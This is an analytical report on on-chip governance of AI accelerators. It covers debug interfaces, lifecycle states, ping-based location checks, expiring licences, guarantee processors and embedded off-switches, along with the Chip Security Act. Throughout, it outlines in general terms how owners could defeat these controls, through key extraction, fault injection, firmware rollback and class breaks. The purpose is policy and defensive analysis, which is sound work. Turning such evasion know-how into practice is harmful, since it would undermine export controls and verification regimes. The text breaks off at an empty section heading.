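# Hidden debug and management interfaces and the security of on-chip AI governance

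## What on-chip governance needs from a chip in someone else's hands

On-chip governance means using functions built into an AI chip to verify or restrict who uses the chip, where, and for what. These chips are AI accelerators, which are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), with circuitry for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Various proposals would have an accelerator report its location, run only under a current licence, or supply proof of the work it has done. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests export control as a promising first use. The United States restricts where its best AI chips may go, but smugglers get round the restrictions, and a chip that stops working without a valid licence is worth less to them. The same functions might later help the parties to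 an international agreement check on each other.

Much of the technology that on-chip governance needs already exists. CNAS points to the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps, and to Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But on-chip governance has to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, whereas ordinary chip security protects the owner from other people.

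*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a new threat model in which "the users themselves could be attackers". According to the paper, engineers designed today's security components with other threats in mind, and those components would become far more attractive targets once a governance scheme relied on them. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company that would rather avoid a regulation as well as a hostile government.

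Confidential computing is the closest thing on the market to a chip that can resist its own operator. It isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the company running the server cannot read it. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists attacks the feature should withstand, including software attacks and basic physical attacks such as tapping the connection between processor and GPU, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), an academic scheme for proving properties of AI models on this hardware, similarly assumes an adversary who controls the host machine completely but does not tamper with the memory wiring or swap one GPU for another.

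That trade-off is sensible in the cloud. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that designers have favoured low overhead over physical resistance, so customers must trust the cloud company to guard the machines, which it has good commercial reasons to do. A firm running smuggled accelerators has good commercial reasons to tamper with them.

### From the factory to the data centre

Tracing a chip from manufacture to use shows where access to it is restricted and why each restriction has a built-in way around it. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has public documentation for the early stages, and Nvidia's documents cover the later ones.

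On-chip governance depends on a chip's root of trust, the small part that all the chip's other security checks rely on and that those checks cannot verify. Much of what makes it trustworthy is held in fuses, one-time programmable bits that manufacturers use to store keys, the chip's identity and a record of which features are enabled. Nvidia, for example, fuses an identity key onto each of its data-centre GPUs.

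A chip has to be tested before it gets an identity. Factories regularly produce defective chips, and engineers need to see inside them to learn why they failed. Chips therefore have a debug port, a connection through which engineers inspect and control the chip's internal state during development, testing and repair, as well as further functions for factory testing. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a test state in which nearly everything is open, including routes into memory that bypass the normal protections. To compensate, the design prevents anyone from writing the chip's most important secrets while it is in that state.

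Undocumented modes are working functions of a chip that its public manuals do not describe, and they often originate as test functions. Leaving a function out of the manual does not lock it. The EU cybersecurity agency's guidance for laboratories that certify secure chips, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), lists the exploitation of test features under its own heading among the methods of attack.

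So the manufacturer has to close the open functions before sale, and does it by advancing the lifecycle state. This is a setting, usually in fuses, that records whether a chip is in testing, in use or back for repair, and so which debug functions are open. OpenTitan has these main states:

| State | Who needs it | Runs code | Debug functions | Factory test functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The factory, to find defects | Yes | Open | Open |
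| Development | Programmers writing the chip's software | Yes | Open | Closed |
| Production | The customer | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Repair return | The manufacturer, to diagnose a failure | Yes | Open | Open |
| Scrap | Anyone retiring the chip | No | Closed | Closed |

Blown fuses cannot be restored, so a chip cannot go back to an earlier lifecycle state. It can still move forward from production to repair return, which reopens all debug access. OpenTitan protects this step with a secret code that differs for each device and stays under the manufacturer's control. The hardware first erases the owner's stored content. It also derives its keys partly from the lifecycle state, so a chip in repair cannot recreate the keys it used in production. A chip that enters repair can never return to service. Customers who don't trust these protections can choose a variant of the production state that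 doesn't allow repair, but then they cannot find out why a chip failed. OpenTitan also omits temporary debug access for chips in production, on the grounds that an outsider could take over the device without its processor detecting the intrusion. Other designs allow authenticated debug, where an engineer must prove authorisation before the port opens.

The erasure and the change of keys protect the owner by stopping the manufacturer from abusing its repair code. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group behind Caliptra, a root-of-trust design for data-centre chips, likewise aims to let the platform's owner authorise changes of lifecycle state. That suits a cloud company guarding its own fleet, but a regulator would not want the owner to make that decision. The loss of keys still helps a regulator somewhat, because a chip in repair can no longer authenticate as the chip it was. But the chip can still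 compute, so a licensing scheme would also have to prevent useful work in that state.

When someone turns the chip on in a data centre, the first code it runs is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon and nobody can change. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain a dedicated security processor that starts from boot ROM as soon as power arrives, and no other firmware may run until it has finished. The chip then goes through secure boot, checking each piece of code for a valid signature before running it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU accepts only firmware with Nvidia's signature, and that hardware then prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.

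The firmware above the boot ROM has to be replaceable so that vendors can fix bugs. CNAS relies heavily on this. In its sketch of a governed chip, a security module blocks operation unless the firmware is up to date, so users have to install each fix. The boot ROM can't be changed, which makes it a good foundation but also makes any mistake in it permanent on every chip already sold. Even correct code can fail under fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's physical operation to cause an error that helps them. For example, a signature check with no logical flaw can give the wrong answer when the chip is pushed outside its normal working conditions.

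Other computers start up alongside the accelerator. Many processors and chipsets contain a management engine, a separate small computer that runs its own code beneath the operating system. The server's board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets operators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. It gives them the equivalent of a keyboard and screen, plus power control, firmware updates and readings from the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that a data centre can have millions of machines, too many to send a technician to each one that hangs. They also warn that the effects can be catastrophic if the wrong person gains this access. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore block every management path to customer data and leave only anonymous information about the card's health available. In confidential mode, they also turn off the debug port.

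Intruders taking over a management controller are a familiar problem in server security. Under on-chip governance, the adversary legitimately has the administrator's password and so doesn't need to break in.

The last step is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs that a remote party can check. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how this works in one of its rack-scale systems. Each attesting component has a private key that nothing outside it can reach, and a chain of certificates links the key to NVIDIA. The statement can also cover the interfaces described above. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of a GPU's attestation, includes fields for secure boot and debug status.

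All of this depends on the key staying secret. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if an owner could read the key out and load it onto a second chip, the second chip could answer location checks while the first was in another country. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that location checks recognise each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

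### What possession adds

A chip's owner can attack it in private, with direct physical access. A remote attacker can only use what the network exposes, and a defender may notice the attempts and cut the connection. ENISA's guidance accounts for the owner's advantage by having evaluators assume that an attacker can buy samples and study them without a time limit. They then score each attack by the time it takes, the expertise and inside knowledge it requires, the number of samples it uses up and the equipment it needs.

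How long a lock must hold depends on what it protects. ENISA notes that if an issuer cancels a card's keys within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is pointless, but if the card contains a key for the whole system, a year's work may still be worthwhile. As a general limit it suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers keep a generation of cards before replacing it. O'Gara and colleagues hope that turnover will protect accelerators in a similar way. If chips last around three years, or if owners upgrade every two, attackers have to keep starting again. This seems right for a rich company that always buys the newest model. It seems less convincing for a buyer under export controls, who may have no legal way to get the next generation and good reason to keep the old one running.

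Spare units matter because some physical attacks work only occasionally, some destroy several chips before they succeed, and some combine measurements from many copies. ENISA treats an attack as impractical to develop if it needs too many samples, with a threshold of 2,000 or lower depending on how many units the manufacturer makes. Getting enough samples is a real obstacle for someone attacking bank cards, but O'Gara and colleagues put the number of accelerators in a frontier developer's training cluster at more than 100,000. Accelerators are expensive, but an owner on that scale could lose a few hundred with little effect.

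The owner can also measure the chip's power draw. This varies with the data the chip handles, so a careful enough record of it can reveal a secret key, and no remote attacker gets readings of the same quality. ENISA classes equipment that costs up to €10,000 to buy as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything above that as bespoke. O'Gara and colleagues observe that electron microscopes and ion-beam tools, which can image and alter finished chips, are getting cheaper. They also put frontier developers' spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A developer with that budget can easily afford a €200,000 instrument, and skilled people are probably the scarcer resource.

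The tiny features, many metal layers and complicated packaging of a modern accelerator offer some protection, because they make it harder for an attacker to find and reach the right spot. They also make alterations harder for an inspector to find. Most existing anti-tamper work concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and has to shed the heat.

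Finally, the owner controls the power and the network. Electronic tamper sensors may stop working when the chip has no power, and a disconnected chip does not receive updates. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat an operator cutting off a customer's power or network as out of scope, which is reasonable when the goal is to protect the customer's secrets. Under on-chip governance, however, the owner may be able to evade the rules simply by disconnecting the chip. The rules therefore have to treat a chip that stops responding as having failed its checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar approach to location checks, in which the regulator can assume a chip is in a forbidden country if the measurements cannot rule that out.

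### Who the adversary is, and how far one success travels

No protection stops every adversary, so the literature sorts adversaries into tiers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the tiers on who the adversary is. Commercial actors who want to escape licence costs or reporting duties will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licensing logic, and Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with them. Well-resourced non-state actors can also mount selective physical attacks, including power measurement and fault injection, with commercially available equipment. States have semiconductor laboratories and can edit a chip's circuits directly, or compromise the supply chain before the chip is finished.

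CNAS distinguishes three settings by how attackers behave. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend a lot but also want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend a lot and do not care whether they are caught.

The two schemes differ on how much security is enough. Ansari argues that tamper-proof chips are the wrong goal. For companies and non-state groups, the lock should make evasion more expensive than compliance. For states, it is enough that an attack leaves traces, much as nuclear inspectors rely on finding evidence of cheating. This favours tamper-evident devices, which show that somebody opened them, over the more demanding tamper-responding kind, which also destroy their secrets or stop working. The argument is good for a treaty whose members admit inspectors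 and fear exposure, but it does little for a smuggled chip, because no inspector will ever see it and its owner is already breaking the law.

Ansari gives a second reason not to worry much about states: physical attacks do not scale, because even a very capable government could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. This is plausible, but whether it helps depends on a distinction that matters more than any of the tiers.

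Some attacks have to be repeated on each chip, while others are class breaks, which work on every unit of a product with little extra effort once somebody has found them. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2017) illustrates the difference with locks. Each mechanical lock takes skill and time to pick. A design flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let someone make a card that opens every door, and if that person publishes the method, people with no skill can open them too.

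The arithmetic is simple. Let *F* be the one-off cost of finding a defeat, *c* the cost of repeating it on each further chip, and *N* the number of chips. The cost per chip is then

*F*/*N* + *c*

Suppose a lock takes €5 million of laboratory work to break. Spread over 100,000 accelerators, that work costs €50 per chip, and if *c*, the added cost of attacking each chip, is close to zero, the attacker pays little more than that. For a large fleet, the cost per chip therefore depends almost entirely on *c*. When Ansari says that physical attacks do not scale, he means that *c* stays high, which is surely true of attacks that require editing individual chips.

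But a physical attack on one chip can also compromise others. ENISA scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another unit, and assumes that a different person repeats it from written instructions. If the first stage yields a master key that all the units share, the second stage scores zero points. A laboratory that opens one chip can then compromise every other chip of that model without anyone touching them. The tiers also overlap for this reason, since a state can do the hard part and a company with no laboratory can use the result.

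Designers can limit class breaks by giving each chip its own secrets, so that a stolen secret opens only one device. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the designs, so that one discovery compromises only a fraction of the chips in use. A vendor can sometimes fix a class break with an update, provided the flaw is in something the update can replace and the owner can be made to install it.

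### Five questions for the record

Nobody has yet used on-chip governance at scale against owners determined to defeat it, but manufacturers have been locking devices against their owners for decades. We can compare those cases by asking five questions about each.

1. What did the lock protect? A limit on a chip's speed, a secret key and a ban on unsigned code fail in different ways, and they matter to different proposals.
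2. What access did the defeat require? A flaw that anyone can use over a network is a different matter from one that takes possession of the chip, and possession is a different matter from possession plus a laboratory. Money and skill belong here too.
3. How long did the lock hold? The clock runs from first sale to the first public defeat, so it gives an upper limit, since people who break locks for profit or for a government may tell no one. A long run can also mean that nobody had much reason to try.
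4. Could the vendor repair it after sale? This turns on whether the flaw was in firmware or in silicon, and on whether owners had any reason to accept the repair. An owner who likes the flaw will decline the update if the device lets them.
5. Did the defeat spread cheaply? If it did, the price of the original research says very little about how well the lock would have protected a fleet.

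## The proposals: location checks, licences, guarantee processors and off-switches

Most of these proposals aim to stop smuggling, but nobody knows how much there is. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview about a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed over ten schemes, which sets a minimum, and researchers estimate the rest with statistical models. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the CSET study, says it matters a lot whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. For the same number of known chips, the total is five times as large at 90%.

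AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through one Indian pharmaceutical company. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user, so a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at each sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to trace these sales. Chips that can report their location are appealing for this reason.

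### Timing the chip's reply

A satellite receiver seems the obvious way to do this, but the owner controls the receiver and can feed it false signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favours measuring delay instead, because delay is harder to fake. The usual name for this is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel there and back, so

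distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km/s. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 20 milliseconds after sending its request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.02 ÷ 2 = 2,000 km away. That would rule out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away.

The formula gives a maximum distance. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Five milliseconds of extra delay adds 500 km to the maximum. Slowing the reply therefore doesn't help a smuggler, because it only makes the chip look further away.

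The bound depends on the signal speed the regulator assumes. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km/s, so the same 20 milliseconds would allow 3,000 km, which puts Hong Kong back in range. A 10-millisecond reply would lower the bound to 1,500 km and exclude it again. The servers therefore need to be fairly close to the chips they check, and several servers in different places narrow the area further. The result is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in. IAPS also finds that a software-only version looks feasible and relatively cheap.

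The timing check locates whatever holds the signing key. If the real chip has moved to another country and somebody forwards the server's question to it, the reply takes longer, but timing can't expose the copied key that O'Gara and colleagues warn about. The scheme therefore depends on the security of the part of the chip that stores the key, the circuit that signs with it, and the firmware that decides what gets signed. Researchers have already defeated attestation on commercial servers, so the link between key and chip is a real concern. The regulator also needs to know which key belongs to which chip and who bought the chip, so IAPS would pair the timing check with a central chip registry.

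### CSET's comparison

CSET researchers Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, ping-based checks, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

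The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods, physical inspection and ping-based checks, on cost and on how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This is strong evidence for buying ping-based checks first, but it does not show how many chips either method would keep out of China. Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations that reduce [their] usefulness". They produce leads that an investigator still has to follow up, and they force smugglers to spend money on evading them. Feldgoise says it is unknowable how much smuggling this extra cost would deter.

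CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. Inspections also seem worth keeping because an inspector can see that a chip is missing from its rack even when its key is still being used to answer location checks.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that version would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. These might include export certificates, periodic location checks through a server, or software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

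The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether they have been illegally diverted. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers techniques that are feasible at enactment.

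Because of that last condition, Commerce could require a timing check that runs on today's chips but would struggle to use this provision to demand a new kind of chip. The quoted requirement also doesn't include making a diverted chip stop working.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, complains that the one-year limit is too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when an inspector is coming can move the evidence beforehand. The range of permitted methods is at least as serious a problem. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals as ways to comply. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the choice as location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found inventory tools insufficiently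 secure. If Commerce accepted them, exporters could satisfy the law with a method that a determined smuggler can evade.

As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law. The House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the final package. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December; Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) carries Politico's account of the endorsement. Negotiators had not released the final text, so the mechanisms and deadlines could still differ from the committee's version. Congress has passed a defence authorisation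 every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act's chances look good.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, which relays the interview, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

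Foster has a stake in the answer and his account rests on his word alone, but it fits the independent work. Besides the IAPS finding on software, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers policymakers a menu of verification methods that they could put in place in about a year. The association also speaks for companies other than Nvidia, and they may find the job harder. "Untested" is a fair description of how well these checks would resist owners who want to defeat them. Nvidia may well be able to build a location check even if no one knows how long it would withstand them.

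Nvidia already has software that can do some of this. Its Fleet Intelligence product can track processors for US government audits, and until recently it was optional for customers. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the software for "neocloud" customers outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. This should help with a customer who has a contract with Nvidia and wants to keep it, because if some of that customer's chips vanish from the audit, somebody can ask where they went. But the chips will still work for a new owner, who has no reason to install Nvidia's software.

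### Licences that expire

Offline licensing is meant to make such chips useless. An accelerator would run only while it had a current licence signed by a regulator, and the regulator could stop it by declining to renew the licence. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could request a licence elsewhere and carry it to the machine.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a minimal version that could reach existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts about a week. The chip handles a licence as follows:

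1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

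Checking a licence's signature is easier than keeping a trustworthy record of which licences the chip has used. Without that record, the owner could reuse one licence forever. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable for storing it because the owner can write to it from outside. Signing the record stops the owner from forging a new one but not from restoring an old one. Petrie therefore prefers a fuse-based counter, which can only go up.

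Fuses are scarce, however. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If it has 100, uses one for each licence and has to last five years, each licence must cover about 18 days. With 20 bits, each must cover three months. A thief who takes the chip just after renewal can use it for that whole period, so a shortage of fuses weakens the regulator's control. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a random request each time it starts, which the regulator signs. The chip then doesn't need a long record of old licences, but its owner needs a new approval after every restart.

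The scheme also needs protection against old firmware. A chip that can return to a version from before the licensing update can escape the scheme, even though the manufacturer signed that version. Rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and blocks only versions below it. If the manufacturer releases a flawed version, an owner can keep using the flaw until they raise the minimum past that version. Petrie wants chips to attest to their stored minimum so that a regulator can check it.

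Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100 accelerator has the necessary features, though they don't show how much secure memory is free. Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He thinks this would be simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of computation.

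A firmware update can only govern chips whose owners install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. These measures would work on a large cloud company, but somebody who already has smuggled chips would refuse the update. The scheme is therefore mainly useful for chips that leave the factory with licensing installed and the minimum firmware version already raised.

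Petrie concedes that this minimal design is open to physical attack. An owner might, for instance, interfere with the meter. Petrie considers this difficult to prevent in general, although several meters that check each other would help. The defence is mainly economic, because the attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. It therefore depends on *c*, the cost of each further chip in the formula above, staying high.

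That bet does not cover the signing keys. Anyone who stole a regulator's key could issue valid licences for every chip, and anyone who stole a manufacturer's key could sign firmware that requires no licence. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. Someone must also decide who deserves a licence, and a smuggler could apply under a false name. The regulator therefore still needs inspections or location checks to find out whether a chip has gone missing before renewing its licence.

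### A security module

CNAS proposes dedicated hardware for the licence check. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain the security module described earlier, which blocks outdated firmware. Where the rules call for it, the module would also require a current licence specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The same module would support remote attestation as well as enforcement.

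The module is a better place for the check than firmware that also does many other things, but the whole scheme then depends on it. A regulator has to trust the module's keys, its record of versions and licences, and its connection to the rest of the chip. An attacker who can make the module approve everything, or make the chip ignore it, defeats the scheme.

CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It proposes starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then making chips tamper-evident, and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. In the meantime, it wants government-run attack exercises and a public prize for finding flaws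 in the security features of today's AI chips.

### A sealed box around the chip

Location checks and licensing can let a regulator locate a chip or turn it off, but they can't show what it has been computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, called flexHEG, which would let a developer prove a claim about its work without revealing the work. A country might prove, for example, that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation.

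A flexHEG device has a guarantee processor, a small computer that watches the accelerator and checks its work against a set of rules. It can sign a certificate that the work complies, and it can stop the accelerator to enforce the rules. A sealed enclosure protects both from physical interference. The device could be designed to stop working unless its firmware is updated regularly, perhaps every three months. Proponents want the design to be open to inspection because the parties would otherwise suspect a backdoor.

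The guarantee processor's effectiveness is limited by the information it receives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists several possible sources, including the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic and power use. The paper's preferred design puts an interlock on the accelerator's data path, so that all data and instructions pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read or control. The system can then treat the accelerator as a black box, with less need to trust its internal workings.

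The interlock also encrypts data that leaves the enclosure. The guarantee processors distribute the encryption keys, so they can track which accelerators are working together and block others from joining. An attacker who compromised one device could still use its keys to read or forge messages from the devices that send it data.

Encryption has a cost, which depends on where the designers draw the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations for each byte. An H100 moves up to 900 billion bytes a second over its fast links to other GPUs and can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting that traffic would take

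(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing capacity, or equivalent extra hardware. Traffic to the H100's memory runs at about 3,000 billion bytes a second, which raises the figure to 11%. Putting the memory inside the enclosure with the chip would avoid the need to encrypt that traffic.

There are four places to put the checks, and the quick options are the weaker ones:

| Where the checks run | Main advantage | Main weakness |
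|---|---|---|
| Hardware built into the chip or its board | Hardest to separate from the accelerator | Needs the chip designer's help and years of preparation |
| Hardware added afterwards | Can work with existing accelerators | Easier to detach |
| Firmware on existing components | Quick, and can reach chips already sold | Relies on the protections those components already have |
| Software on the server, backed by attestation | Quickest, and outsiders can write it | Can show what ran but cannot stop the owner running something else |

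For built-in hardware, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they were interested in adding it to existing machines. They suggest replacing the network card, since it already handles traffic between servers, or the server's management hardware. A typical BMC is built into the motherboard, but some newer servers put the same functions on a plug-in module that is relatively easy to replace. Because the module sits off the main data path, an attacker could give it false readings more easily than the network card.

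### What the enclosure has to do

The kind of enclosure needed depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use. If a developer only has to prove what it did in the past, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responding enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an attacker can remove the controls. Without one, a government that decided to break its promise could remove the controls and keep using the accelerator.

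Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a conductive mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its keys or permanently damages the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner disconnects the power. Some cryptographic devices already have sealed enclosures, but a single AI accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in.

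Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. An enclosure around a whole server or rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it contains more parts that can fail, and for security nobody should open it. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. One answer is to seal in spare accelerators so that the system can keep running when a few fail.

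Another design derives the chip's secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure itself. Opening the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, with no battery needed. To also disable the chip, the designers would have to use that key to encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that if one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, an attacker could use it to get around the seal on every device, which is known as a class break.

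They think a company breaking domestic rules would probably involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. A state cheating secretly on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands. A state could also help design the system and plant a subtle weakness in it years before breaking the treaty.

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures by physical attack, but they cannot say what it would cost to do this on each additional device. That cost is the most important number for a licensing scheme, since an evader needs thousands of working chips, but it matters much less for protecting a secret AI model, where breaching one device may be enough.

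### Thousands of off-switches

A single security module gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small security blocks inside the accelerator. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. If many blocks disable their operations, the chip's results are useless.

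When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. That body returns a licence signed for that number, and the block checks the licence and increases its allowance. The allowance falls with each operation, and the block stops at zero. Petrie considers it necessary for the chip to turn itself off unless somebody renews its permission, because a regulator can't send an "off" signal to a hidden, disconnected chip.

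The random numbers replace the record of used licences that made the firmware design so dependent on fuses. An old licence works again only if a block repeats the licence's number. If a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years, the total is about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any previous one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

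The blocks would take up little room. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. In the main design, each block stores only the authorising body's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so the blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract.

An attacker here has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one way in. Fault injection that occasionally works on one check is unlikely to work on thousands, particularly if they run at different times. Editing the circuits would take thousands of precise alterations on every chip, and most common editing tools cannot resolve the features of the most advanced chips. This is the most direct attempt among the proposals to keep *c* high.

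Repeating the same block doesn't protect against a logical flaw that every copy shares, because an attacker who finds it once can use it everywhere. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. The version without cryptography is weaker. It relies on a store of 10,000 secret bits and reveals up to 50 with each monthly licence. Over five years, a chip might use about 100 licences, allowing for some restarts, and an attacker may then know half the bits. Guessing the unknown half of the bits in a new licence would take roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

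Anyone with a stolen authorisation key could bypass the off-switches completely, as with firmware licensing. Petrie suggests splitting control of the keys among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. The regulator would also have to trust the chip factory and the blocks' random number generators, which are difficult to verify. Petrie suggests that auditors take apart and image a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes.

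Petrie's design is mainly meant to resist a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars to spend that is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks chips it possesses is a more ambitious goal, and Petrie recommends adding ordinary sealed enclosures as further protection. The case for the design is still theoretical because it hasn't been tested by attacking a working chip. The design also requires new chips, so it can't help with accelerators already sold.

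New chips also need factory test functions. Before sale, the manufacturer would have to permanently disable any that let engineers bypass the blocks, or the owner might be able to bypass them all through a single function.

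## Undocumented modes and factory test access: VIA, ProASIC3 and Apple

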